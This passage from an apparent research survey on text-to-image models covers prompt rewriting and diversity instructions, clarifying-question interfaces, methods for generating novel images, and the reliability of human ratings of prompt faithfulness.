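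*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to get roughly the effect of a rewritten prompt from the plain one. The trained model matched the rewriter on prompts that needed detail and achieved 41 percent of the rewriter's gain on prompts that needed inference. Extra vectors after the prompt carry part of the added content. Replacing them with the vectors from a different prompt lowered the inference score below that of the untrained model. Such a system adds content without writing a revised prompt that users could inspect.

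Outsiders can't repeat the 2023 comparison on some of the main commercial systems. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), GPT-Image-2.5 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image always run their language model. Alibaba lets developers switch rewriting on or off for Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, so researchers could run the picture-copying task on that system with and without it. Until someone does so on a current system, the 58 percent figure applies only to the 2023 versions of DALL-E 3 and GPT-4.

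### Diversity instructions and historical accuracy

A diversity instruction is a narrower kind of rewriting, and some of its results can be checked against historical fact. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark built from 756 records, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each record names a historical event, a group of participants, which races or genders were present in the group, and which were most common. GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled the groups using retrieved Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of the records and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

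The team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for pictures showing the faces of representative participants, then repeated each request with one of two additions. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups" (or gender groups), and the other added the condition "if all individuals can be" such a participant irrespective of skin colour, race or gender. A program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and assigned each to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

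Two of the benchmark's measures matter most here. *Involved accuracy* is the share of all possible groups that the picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. *Diversity divergence* is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the record, divided by the number of possible groups.

Suppose the record lists only white participants and the picture shows four white faces, one Black face and one East Asian face. The picture correctly includes white people and correctly leaves out four other groups, so involved accuracy is (1 + 4)/7, or 71 percent. It shows three groups and the record lists one, so the divergence is (3 − 1)/7, or 29 percent.

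If all six faces are Black, five groups are still correctly absent, so involved accuracy is again 71 percent. The divergence is (1 − 1)/7 = 0, although every face is wrong, because divergence measures only whether a picture has too many or too few groups. A third measure, which checks the most common group, distinguishes the two pictures, giving the mixed one 100 percent and the all-Black one 71 percent.

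Wan and colleagues report that the instructions lowered factual accuracy by an average of 11.03 percent and raised divergence by 181.66 percent, both in relative terms. DALL-E 3's involved accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for both race and gender. The 181.66 percent figure averages DALL-E 3's increases in divergence of about 57 percent for race and 307 percent for gender. The relative increase for gender is so large because divergence started at only 5.2 percent and rose to about 21 percent. For race, the average number of surplus groups per picture rose from 1.3 to 2.1.

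One of DALL-E 3's two gender results with the diversity instructions is identical to a Stable Diffusion result on all four of the benchmark's measures, which may be a copying error. DALL-E 3 had nearly the same divergence with the other instruction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the suspect result. Stable Diffusion's accuracy also fell, but only by 3 to 5 points for race.

The experiment probably had no true baseline for DALL-E 3, because the team used OpenAI's default settings, which already rewrote prompts to vary the people shown. The results may therefore show the effect of adding a second diversity instruction to the first. The experiment's diversity instruction was also part of the prompt, so a picture of racially mixed Founding Fathers followed the prompt but was factually wrong, as were Gemini's pictures of German soldiers.

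FairFace also makes errors. If it mislabels 5 percent of faces, a picture of ten people from one group has a 40 percent chance of having at least one mislabeled face (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Each wrong label can add a group that isn't there, which would lower accuracy even for a perfect picture. Unless the instruction also changes the number of faces, comparisons with and without it are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same errors affect both sides. The labels describe how the classifier categorizes a drawn face, and the team stresses that they are not anyone's own racial or gender identity.

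The proposed repair, *Fact-Augmented Intervention*, adds historical facts about the group to the prompt. A language model either recalls them or extracts them from Wikipedia passages. The team compared this with simply telling the language model to think step by step. These are the results for DALL-E 3 on race:

| Added to the request | Involved accuracy: "diverse" wording | Involved accuracy: "irrespective" wording | Divergence: "diverse" wording | Divergence: "irrespective" wording |
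|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no diversity instruction) | 64.9% | 64.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| Instruction and recalled facts | 66.1% | 60.9% | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| Instruction and retrieved facts | 68.6% | 69.5% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

Retrieved facts more than made up for the damage. But the test favoured them, because the repair searched Wikipedia with the same queries the team had used to label the records and so could, in effect, look up the correct answers. The result shows that DALL-E 3 draws a group more accurately when the prompt states its makeup, but it is weaker evidence of how well a system would find that makeup on its own.

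Reasoning alone recovered most of the accuracy for race but almost none for gender. A language model could correctly identify that only men took part in an event and then, because of the diversity instruction, plan how to include women. Newer systems that reason and search before generating an image could fail in the same way, because finding the right fact doesn't help if another instruction overrides it. The percentages apply only to the two models tested.

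### Asking instead of guessing

Rewriters and diversity instructions both fill in details that the user didn't specify. A system could ask the user about them instead. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) tested this with a simulated user, a program that was given a target image and answered another program's questions before that program drew. The resulting images scored at least twice as high on VQAScore, an automatic measure of agreement between image and text, as images drawn straight from the prompt. The simulation doesn't show whether real users would tire of the questions.

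Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, tried questions on real people with their own goals. Their program shows sample pictures for each possible answer, so the user can click on one instead of describing it. To choose a question, a language model estimates the probability *pᵢ* of each answer, and the program picks the question with the largest value of

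α × ( −Σᵢ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* ),

where α is the importance of the feature and the part in brackets is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the language model thinks a doctor has a 95 percent chance of wearing a white coat, and is evenly split on whether the scene is indoors. With logarithms to base 2, the coat has an entropy of 0.29 and the setting an entropy of 1. If both matter equally, the program asks about the setting. This saves the user time, but it also means that the program seldom asks about the strongest defaults, because those are the answers the language model is most sure of.

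In a study with 128 people, half used this program, which asked them questions and wrote their final prompts, and half wrote and revised their own prompts. The program's users rated the match with their intentions 19.8 percent higher, with no significant difference in workload, although they found only 53 percent of the questions useful. The improvement could have come partly from better wording, but a test with simulated users suggests that wording was not the main cause. On professional design tasks, similarity to a reference image was 0.554 for the original prompt, 0.557 after automatic rewriting and 0.621 after questions.

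Choosing between pictures also helped in an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, in which 500 people tried to reproduce a target image with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some could only edit their prompts, and their last image was closer to the target than their first in 55 percent of cases. Others picked from variations that a trained program suggested, and their last image was closer in 74 percent of cases.

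Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) directly compared guessing with asking in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions, then trained a language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The model's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description. After training, it recovered 78.2 percent of the hidden details in new descriptions when it could ask one question per hidden detail, and 13.6 percent when it had to guess. Before training, the figures were 27.7 and 14.8 percent, so training improved its questions but not its guesses.

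The team then tested the trained and untrained versions with 76 people over 456 rounds. As in the 2023 experiment, participants tried to reproduce a picture, but they could now answer up to 15 questions and stop at any time. With the trained version, they answered fewer questions (2.81 on average, compared with 4.90) and finished sooner, though the questions were longer. Their final images also improved more on the images their first prompts would have produced. No participants used an assistant that rewrote the prompt without asking, so the evidence that asking works better than guessing still comes from simulated users.

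Knowing when to stop asking questions is harder. When the trained model could choose how many to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. It was also working towards a fixed picture, whereas many users have no complete picture in mind. One participant in Wen and colleagues' study started with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pastel murals and pop art. Wen and colleagues think some of these preferences formed only when the participant saw the options. If so, there was no earlier intention for a rewriter to guess.

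## Creative work that seeks departures from the prompt

Some people use image generators hoping for pictures they would not have thought of. DeepDream, the best-known early program for this, took no text prompt, so its pictures departed from an input image instead.

### DeepDream

DeepDream began as a way to inspect networks that classify photographs. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), all at Google, described how to make such a network exaggerate what it detects. The program feeds a picture *x* into the network and picks one layer, ℓ. The layer's activations *a*_ℓ(*x*) are numbers that measure how strongly each of its features is present. The program then changes the pixels in the direction that most increases

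½ ‖ *a*_ℓ(*x*) ‖²

and repeats the process. This is gradient ascent on the image, since the pixels change while the network stays fixed. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first change makes it more like one, so the bird features respond more strongly on the next pass, until a detailed bird appears. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornaments, and higher ones produce whole objects. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so it filled skies with creatures such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish".

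In a related test, the team started from noise and pushed the picture towards the class "dumbbell". In an early example of a default, the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm.

Mordvintsev told Artnome (2018) that he had been trying to make a network add detail to photographs for super-resolution, but it added details he did not expect. Two weeks after the first post, the team released its code in *DeepDream* (2015), and artists began to use it. In *Deepdream prototypes*, Kogan (2015) made animations by repeatedly zooming into the output and switching between layers, which also produced rarer forms such as chalice-like bowls. Artists could choose the starting picture, the layer and the number of passes, but had only indirect control over what appeared.

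### Art that fits no style

Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *CAN*, quote a critic who compared most DeepDream images to "dorm-room mandalas". They explain such reactions with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's theory that people prefer moderate stimulation, because too little novelty bores them and too much repels them. They therefore designed their own system to make art that is "novel, but not too novel".

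The system, a Creative Adversarial Network, modifies an older kind of image generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network generates pictures from random numbers, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by fooling the discriminator, which gives it no reason to depart from existing art. Elgammal and colleagues also trained the discriminator to recognise 25 styles, from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art, using about 75,000 paintings. The generator minimises

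log(1 − *D*) − Σₖ [ (1/*K*) log *p*ₖ + (1 − 1/*K*) log(1 − *p*ₖ) ],

where *D* is the discriminator's probability that the picture is real art, *p*ₖ is its probability for style *k*, and *K* is 25. The first term falls as the picture becomes more convincing as art. The sum contributes least, about 4.2, when all styles are equally likely. If the discriminator is 99 percent sure of one style, the contribution rises to about 11.9, so even a convincing Impressionist landscape incurs a large penalty.

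The team asked people recruited online whether an artist or a computer had made each picture. This was the first question in the first experiment, which had 18 participants. In the second experiment, it came after five other questions about the picture, and the ordinary GAN produced larger images than in the first.

| Pictures | Judged to be by an artist, first experiment | Judged to be by an artist, second experiment |
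|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% |
| Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% |
| Paintings from the Art Basel 2016 fair | 41% | 48% |

The win over Art Basel is less impressive because the team had left out paintings with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which are among the best signs of a human painter. Passing as human also does not show creativity, since, as the team concedes, a system that copied human art perfectly would do even better.

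A comparison by art history students is more informative because it isolates the effect of the penalty for recognisable styles. The students compared pairs of pictures, one from the full system and one from a version that learned the styles but had no penalty. They chose the full system's picture as more novel 59 percent of the time and as more appealing 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The penalty therefore seems to help modestly.

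Ratings of novelty from the general public are harder to interpret, because raters may not know what is new in art. In the second experiment, the Art Basel paintings got the lowest novelty score of the four sets (2.69 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for the new system), even though most of them were recent.

### New members of a familiar category

A user who asks a text-to-image model for "a new type of pet" usually gets a familiar one, partly because guidance favours typical pictures. Researchers have tried several ways to make the model produce less typical ones.

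Richardson, Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in *ConceptLab*, search for an invented word whose pictures belong to a category but resemble none of its known members. The word is a vector *v* that the program adjusts while the image model, Kandinsky 2.1, stays fixed:

1. The program starts with the vector for "pet" and puts it into a phrase such as "a photo of a …".
2. Part of Kandinsky predicts a CLIP image vector for the phrase.
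3. The program adjusts *v* to reduce *S*_neg + λ(1 − *S*_pos). *S*_pos is the predicted vector's similarity to "pet", *S*_neg is its average similarity to known pets such as "cat" and "dog", and λ is normally 1. An extra penalty applies to the closest known pet.
4. Every 250 steps, the program generates a picture and asks a vision-language model what kind of pet it shows. If the answer is "hamster", that word joins the list to avoid.

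The team also had to limit the similarity scores, because otherwise the program could raise them by writing the category's name in the picture.

In a study with 30 people, ConceptLab scored 3.77 out of 5 for staying in the category while avoiding the specified members. Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky scored 1.90 and 1.79 with *negative prompts*, which list what a picture should not show. The tests gave each method two members to avoid, such as cats and dogs, so a picture of an ordinary hamster would have deserved a high rating. The study is therefore good evidence that ConceptLab avoids what it is told to avoid, but little evidence that it is creative.

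ConceptLab needs about eight minutes to learn a word. Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, instead ask the questions while generating a single picture. At each of 28 denoising steps, their program estimates the finished picture, queries a vision-language model about what type of pet it shows, and adds the answer to the negative prompt. The sampler then applies the usual guidance formula with the negative prompt in place of the empty prompt. If the picture starts to look like a cat, the sampler therefore steers it away from cats, and later away from whatever it resembles next. This raises the time per picture from 22 seconds to between 35 and 71 seconds, depending on the vision-language model.

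The vision-language model's answers have to fit the particular picture. Golan and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o could not name an object's type, across pets, plants, garments and vehicles. The share was 40 percent for the adaptive method with the vision-language model that scored best on this test, 23 percent when Stable Diffusion 3.5 was just asked for something "creative", and 10 percent with a fixed list of 28 common types to avoid. Reusing a list of answers from another seed gave 6.5 percent. With the weakest vision-language model, however, the adaptive method reached 16 percent, less than the 23 percent from the word "creative" alone.

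*Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (Han, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, which splits the features in the image network's early and middle blocks into coarse patterns and fine detail, then multiplies only the coarse part by a factor λ. Amplifying the fine detail as well produced noise and coloured tiles. C3 sets λ to the largest value that keeps a usability score at or above 70 or 80 percent of its original level, depending on the model. The score combines visual appeal and CLIP agreement with the prompt.

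Han and colleagues asked 31 people, and Golan and colleagues asked 25, to rate novelty and how recognisable the object still was, each on a scale of 1 to 5. The first row shows ordinary models prompted for something creative or new. Han and colleagues used SDXL-Lightning, and Golan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Method | Novelty, Han and colleagues | Recognisable, Han and colleagues | Novelty, Golan and colleagues | Recognisable, Golan and colleagues |
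|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 2.65 | 4.62 | 1.75 | 4.89 |
| C3 | 4.12 | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.95 |
| ConceptLab | 3.65 | 2.97 | 3.50 | 3.95 |
| Adaptive negative prompting | – | – | 4.55 | 4.50 |

The studies disagree about whether C3 or ConceptLab is more novel, and each team's own method came first in its study. Han and colleagues also showed only the nine images per method that they considered most creative, so their results reflect each method's best output more than its usual output. Both studies found that all these methods produce more novelty than the prompt alone, but the findings don't establish a ranking.

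### How to score a surprise

Choosing images by a faithfulness score alone tends to favour ordinary ones. In the tests by Golan and colleagues, ordinary Stable Diffusion images had an average CLIP similarity to the prompt of 0.282, compared with 0.264 for the adaptive method. FID, a common measure of the distance between two sets of images, also favours ordinary images when the comparison set consists of typical images and a low distance counts as good.

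Han and colleagues reversed FID so that a greater distance from ordinary chairs was better, but only up to a limit. They set the limit at the distance between pictures of the object and pictures of a related one, such as a sofa, because a chair that differs more than that may no longer be a chair. The limit averaged 248 across five kinds of object. C3 scored between 155 and 164, while ConceptLab scored 251.

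Without such a limit, a novelty score rewards nonsense. Song and Elgammal (2026), in *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, define the novelty of an image *x* as

−log *P*(*x* | *M*),

where *M* is a model of the images that a prompt usually produces. To build *M*, they generate 5,000 image vectors, compress each to 50 numbers and fit a bell curve. Under a bell curve, novelty grows with the square of the distance from the average, so it has no maximum. An image vector far from every handbag would beat the most inventive handbag.

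They demonstrated this by training a model to maximise novelty with the safeguards switched off, then asking people to rate its aliens for creativity. The default alien scored 1, and a picture that no longer showed an alien scored 0. Ratings rose to about 4 as training went on, then fell to 0.

Their full method has two safeguards. One keeps the image close to the prompt, as measured by CLIP. The other uses a vision-language model to check every 25 steps whether the picture still shows, say, a fruit, and stops the process if it doesn't. Both were necessary. Without the second, the fruit became a human figure with small fruit motifs, which still passed the CLIP check. With both in place, 75 percent of participants found the method's vehicles more creative than ConceptLab's, and 71 percent preferred its aliens. *Self-Creative Text-to-Object Generation using Semantic-Aware Spatial Weighting*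 (2026) likewise trains with one loss for similarity to the text and another for difference from the original image.

A single formula can also combine the two aims. *Relative typicality*, which Golan and colleagues adapted from ConceptLab's evaluation, is

*T* = sim(image, "pet") − max[ sim(image, "cat"), sim(image, "dog"), … ].

Suppose a typical cat has a similarity of 0.26 to "pet" and 0.29 to "cat", which gives a score of 0.26 − 0.29 = −0.03. A strange but recognisable pet might score 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02. Random static might have a similarity of 0.15 to every word, which gives a score of 0. The formula sensibly ranks the strange pet first, the static second and the typical cat last.

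The score does worse on real results. C3 scored 1.08 (after multiplication by 100), below the 1.65 for asking Stable Diffusion 3.5 for something creative, although people found C3 much more novel. ConceptLab scored 1.92, but it optimises nearly the same quantity that the score measures, and it sometimes produces cups with no hollow and sofas with no seat. Separate scores for novelty and validity are therefore safer, because readers can see what a method gives up.

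How often creative images still show the named object depends heavily on the object. When Han and colleagues used a vision-language model to check ConceptLab's pictures, it recognized the named object in 66 percent of the garment pictures but only 1 percent of the chair pictures. Even a recognizable object might not work. C3 sometimes produces novel objects that have lost some of their function, and its usability score is too crude to detect this.

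### Creativity as professional skill

In the subtitle of *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) promise to move evaluation "from generation to creation". The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. Its 56 criteria fall into five groups: quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. Eighty art-school graduates labelled more than 130,000 images to train a judge model, which marks each criterion as a fail (0 points), a pass (60), excellent (100) or not applicable (left out of the scoring).

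Creative generation separated the 18 tested models more than any other group of criteria. On the Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 scored 75.2 and Kling Image 2.1 scored 44.7. But the criterion that separated models most was the accuracy of text in the picture, which the benchmark classes as creative generation. Other criteria in the group cover storyboards, comics, fonts and product design. The benchmark therefore largely tests whether a model can carry out a creative commission, rather than whether it can produce something surprising.

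None of the five groups covers unrequested content. An added dog can change the result only through another criterion, for example by spoiling the composition or improving the story. The final score does not show whether a high mark came from requested content or from content the model added.

The points also discourage risk. A bold choice that can only be excellent or fail outscores a safe pass on average only if it succeeds more than 60 percent of the time. But artists often make many pictures and keep the best, so a model with a poor average score could still suit them well. At a 20 percent success rate, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

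The judge model's ranking of image models for creative generation correlates closely with experts' rankings (0.92 in Chinese and 0.90 in English). These correlations are based on rankings of whole models, so they don't show that the judge can identify a good surprise in a single picture.

### When artists want surprise

Whether artists welcome a surprise depends partly on how far along the work is. In *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025), participants found random or vague pictures useful for brainstorming, especially when they only wanted to borrow an element. But they wanted fidelity and control for work they had committed to. One participant thought failed pictures could be "more helpful than the successful ones", but also wanted tools in Photoshop or Procreate that would fix proportions and lighting.

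Two artists interviewed for *PrompTHis* (2024) often started without a specific idea. When one prompt contained the words "head" and "shoulder", shampoo appeared in the picture, presumably because of the brand Head & Shoulders. Another time, the model added robotic animals, and one artist liked them enough to ask for them in his next prompt.

*The Prompt Artists* (2023), a study based on interviews, observations and a survey of prolific users, found that some look for "glitches" they can turn into their own styles. A glitch has to be repeatable to serve as a style, so these artists need some control over it. *Latent-surrealism* (2026) links the absurd hybrids that image models produce to Surrealism and Dada, whose artists also valued the absurd.

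*AI-Experiment* (2026) describes how a model's error changed a painter's later work. The team trained a model on paintings by Hans Furer, who regularly used plain backgrounds, but the model produced crowded ones. The team writes that a computer scientist would call this a hallucination, but Furer found it creative and began to experiment with wild backgrounds himself. This is only one painter, but the change in his work is stronger evidence of inspiration than a rating on a scale.

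Improved models may be less useful for this purpose. Some of the queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) enjoyed the weird, surreal look of images from early models and called newer, more realistic models "corny".

Artists still get frustrated when they can't control the results. According to earlier research summarised in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), users often can't tell whether a mismatch comes from their prompt or from the model. This makes it hard to remove unwelcome surprises or repeat welcome ones. Midjourney's "chaos" and "weird" settings control how much a picture varies, but not which parts vary. *PromptPaint* (2023) tested tools that offer more control. Seven participants blended prompts to explore images that are hard to describe, and seven used another tool to apply a prompt to a chosen part of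 the picture. But when one participant blended a man's face with a satellite image, a small adjustment could change the picture drastically.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews and small user studies, which are better at showing why artists value or reject surprises than how many do.

### Whether a requested surprise is a departure

A chair shaped like a breaking wave can reasonably be seen as following the prompt "a creative chair" rather than departing from it. On this view, a plain chair is the error, and the novelty methods make the model more faithful. The experiments partly support this. Without the word "creative" in the prompt, C3 produces ordinary objects, and the images from adaptive negative prompting lose much of their novelty.

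One could reply that the wave is still an addition, because the prompt includes a request for something unusual but doesn't specify what. But in that broad sense, a doctor's height is also an addition whenever the prompt doesn't specify it.

A user who asks for something creative can't fully know what will satisfy the request until the picture exists. Someone who wants a red chair knows in advance what would count as red, but a user who asks for a creative chair may get two equally unusual chairs, love one and reject the other. Both are faithful to the prompt, so faithfulness can't explain the preference.

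The objection therefore holds for the novelty itself, which the user requested, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the wave. It also doesn't apply to Furer's crowded backgrounds or the robotic animals, which nobody had requested in any form.

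## How human raters and voters judge faithfulness

Evaluations of image models often ask people a single question that mixes faithfulness to the prompt with personal preference. Someone who prefers one creative chair to another, equally unusual one is judging something other than faithfulness. Researchers also use human ratings to check automatic scores, so flaws in the ratings can distort those checks. Human ratings are best treated as measurements that depend on the question, the raters and the prompts.

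### What each question can detect

Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, compared four rating methods:

- *Overall rating*: the rater answers "How consistent is the image with the prompt?" on a scale from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (consistent).
- *Element questions*: the rater answers a series of questions that a language model wrote from the prompt, such as whether there is a bicycle. The method comes from *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), which hired paid contractors to answer such questions.
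- *Word marking*: the rater clicks on each word of the prompt that the image gets wrong.
- *Side-by-side choice*: the rater sees two images made from the same prompt and answers "Which image is more consistent?"

All four methods let raters say they are unsure. Wiles and colleagues took word marking from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, whose raters also marked regions of the image that looked wrong or did not match the text.

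Suppose a rater judges two faulty pictures of "a doctor beside a red bicycle". One lacks the bicycle, and the other has everything requested plus a dog. These are the likely results:

| Method | Bicycle missing | Dog added |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Low | 5, or less if the rater minds the dog |
| Element questions (doctor, bicycle, red, beside) | 25% | 100% |
| Word marking | 33% to 83% | 100% |
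| Region marking | No obvious region to mark | The rater can mark the dog |
| Side-by-side choice against a correct picture | Loses | Loses, ties or wins |

Raters can't report an unrequested dog through element questions or word marking, because no question or word refers to it. They can mark the dog's region in the image, but region marking is poorly suited to omissions. A study that counts both additions and omissions therefore needs to collect both word and region marks, and it must tell raters whether an unrequested dog counts as a mismatch.

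Word marking gives a range of scores because the instructions may not say which words to mark for a given fault. Two raters can see the same fault, but one marks only "bicycle" and leaves five of the six words correct, while the other marks "beside a red bicycle" and leaves two.

### Agreement beyond chance

If two people rate the same pictures, their answers will sometimes match by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

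κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but said "yes" as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two raters look at 100 pictures and answer two questions about each. In this invented example, they say "yes" equally often:

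| | Is the bicycle missing? | Is there an unwanted addition? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 5 |
| Only one says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Both say no | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The raters agree on 90 pictures in both cases, but for additions most of that agreement comes from pictures in which neither rater saw a problem. They agree on only 5 of the 15 additions that at least one of them reported, compared with 45 of 55 missing bicycles. Kappa tends to be lower when one answer is rare, so the counts are worth reporting too.

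Raters are likely to agree more often about missing objects than about added ones. If a prompt asks for a doctor and a bicycle in a street scene, both raters know to look for the bicycle and can usually see whether it is there. To report an addition, a rater has to notice it without being told what to look for, then decide whether the prompt implies it and whether it matters. Two careful people can differ at each step. For example, one may think that a street scene implies a passing dog, while the other thinks that the dog distracts from the doctor.

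Studies with more than two raters often use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can count a disagreement between ratings of 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

### Unreliable ratings in early research

Until recently, researchers seldom checked whether raters agreed with each other. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers, mostly from computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Readers therefore could not tell whether a second group of raters would have favored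 the same model.

Otani and colleagues then showed how much agreement between raters depends on the wording of questions and labels. They asked crowdworkers to rate 100 Stable Diffusion images and 100 real photographs for realism and for how well they matched a caption. With the usual vague labels on a five-point scale, alpha for caption match was 0.07, hardly better than chance. More specific questions and labels raised it to 0.26. Asking whether the image looked AI-generated or real, instead of asking about its general quality, raised alpha for realism from 0.18 to 0.39.

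The choice of workers had an even larger effect. The team compared workers qualified only by a record of many approved tasks with "Masters", whom the crowdsourcing platform selects for good performance. The experienced workers typically spent 12 seconds on a task and the Masters 25. Alpha for agreement with the caption was 0.10 for the experienced workers and 0.44 for the Masters. The experienced workers gave the Stable Diffusion images 3.81 out of 5 for realism, while the Masters gave them 2.65, so such a score is hard to interpret if a paper doesn't say how it recruited its raters.

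Many of the surveyed papers also relied on small samples, with fewer than 100 rated images per model. When Otani and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their own ratings of 1,000 captions, the ranking of four models could change from one sample to the next. They needed more than 100 prompts for consistent conclusions, and elsewhere they recommend more than 500. The number of raters matters too. With only a few ratings per image, Stable Diffusion's images occasionally scored higher than real photographs for matching the photographs' own captions.

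### Gecko: the same models under different questions

Wiles and colleagues went further by applying all four of their methods to the same images. They used 2,000 prompts, in two sets of about 1,000. One set, Gecko(R), resamples prompts from ten existing datasets to cover more skills. The other, Gecko(S), covers 12 skills and 36 sub-skills. The team wrote most of its prompts with a language model and checked them by hand. Its counting prompts, for example, range from "2 cats" to "1 baobab, 2 cats and 3 dogs".

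Forty people rated images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL, and two Google models, Muse and a version of Imagen. They gave about 108,000 answers in 2,675 hours, or roughly 90 seconds per answer. These are the average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Gecko(R): words | Gecko(R): overall | Gecko(R): questions | Gecko(S): words | Gecko(S): overall | Gecko(S): questions |
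|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

The winning model depends on the prompt set. Under all three methods, SDXL ranks first on Gecko(R) and Muse ranks first on Gecko(S). The method can change the rankings below first place. On Gecko(R), Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a close second on word marking and overall ratings but last on element questions.

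Part of this may come from the raters rather than the images. In word marking on Gecko(R), raters answered "unsure" 44 percent of the time for Imagen and 41 percent for Muse, but only 20 percent for SDXL and 13 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5. All four models received the same prompts, so prompt difficulty can't explain the difference. The two models with the most "unsure" responses also had the lowest word scores. Perhaps different people rated different models, and some were more willing than others to admit doubt.

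Average scores can also differ by chance, so Wiles and colleagues tested each pair of models for statistical significance. SDXL's lead over Muse on Gecko(R) mostly disappeared, and they judged Muse the best model overall. They then kept only the prompts on which raters agreed fairly well, 531 from Gecko(R) and 725 from Gecko(S). On those 725 Gecko(S) prompts, all four methods ranked every pair of models the same way. This makes the ranking more dependable for those prompts, but the team acknowledges that the prompts may be easier. Excluding prompts that raters disagree about also removes some of the cases where faithfulness is hardest to define.

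Raters agreed more when they judged parts of a prompt separately. On Gecko(S), alpha was between 0.70 and 0.75 for element questions and between 0.67 and 0.72 for word marking, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 for overall ratings and 0.49 to 0.60 for side-by-side choices. Word marking took only about 30 seconds longer per image than an overall rating. People should disagree when two images are equally good, so the low agreement on side-by-side choices doesn't prove that comparison is a bad method.

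Comparing images in pairs does seem to make judge models more consistent. In *GenArena*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran one judge model five times on the same material. On one dataset, its alpha across runs was 0.86 when it compared pairs and 0.73 when it scored images one at a time. These figures measure the judge's consistency with itself, whereas Gecko measured agreement between different people.

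High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct score either, because raters can all agree on the answer to a flawed question. For a prompt that asked for no cars, Gecko's raters marked every word as correct for all four models. The same images scored only 50 to 67 percent on the element questions, because the program that generated the questions had mishandled the negation, so raters were asked whether there were cars.

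The prompts that divided raters give some indirect support to the idea that open content causes disagreement. Raters agreed about "five cats" and "a green boat", but not about "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal", since the prompt doesn't specify what makes a sculpture futuristic. Some disagreements had other causes. For example, not every rater would recognise a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Length also played a part, as the Gecko(R) prompts with the most disagreement averaged 173 characters and those with the most agreement averaged 54. Gecko can't show how much raters disagree about additions, because none of its methods asked specifically about them.

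### Preference votes and public arenas

Gecko's raters were asked to judge consistency with the prompt, but for many larger datasets people were only asked which picture they preferred. Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset from 2023, contains more than half a million such choices. Users of a web app wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked the one they liked better or declared a tie. Developers use these datasets to train judge models, which they can then use to train image models. The image models can therefore learn to produce whatever attracts voters.

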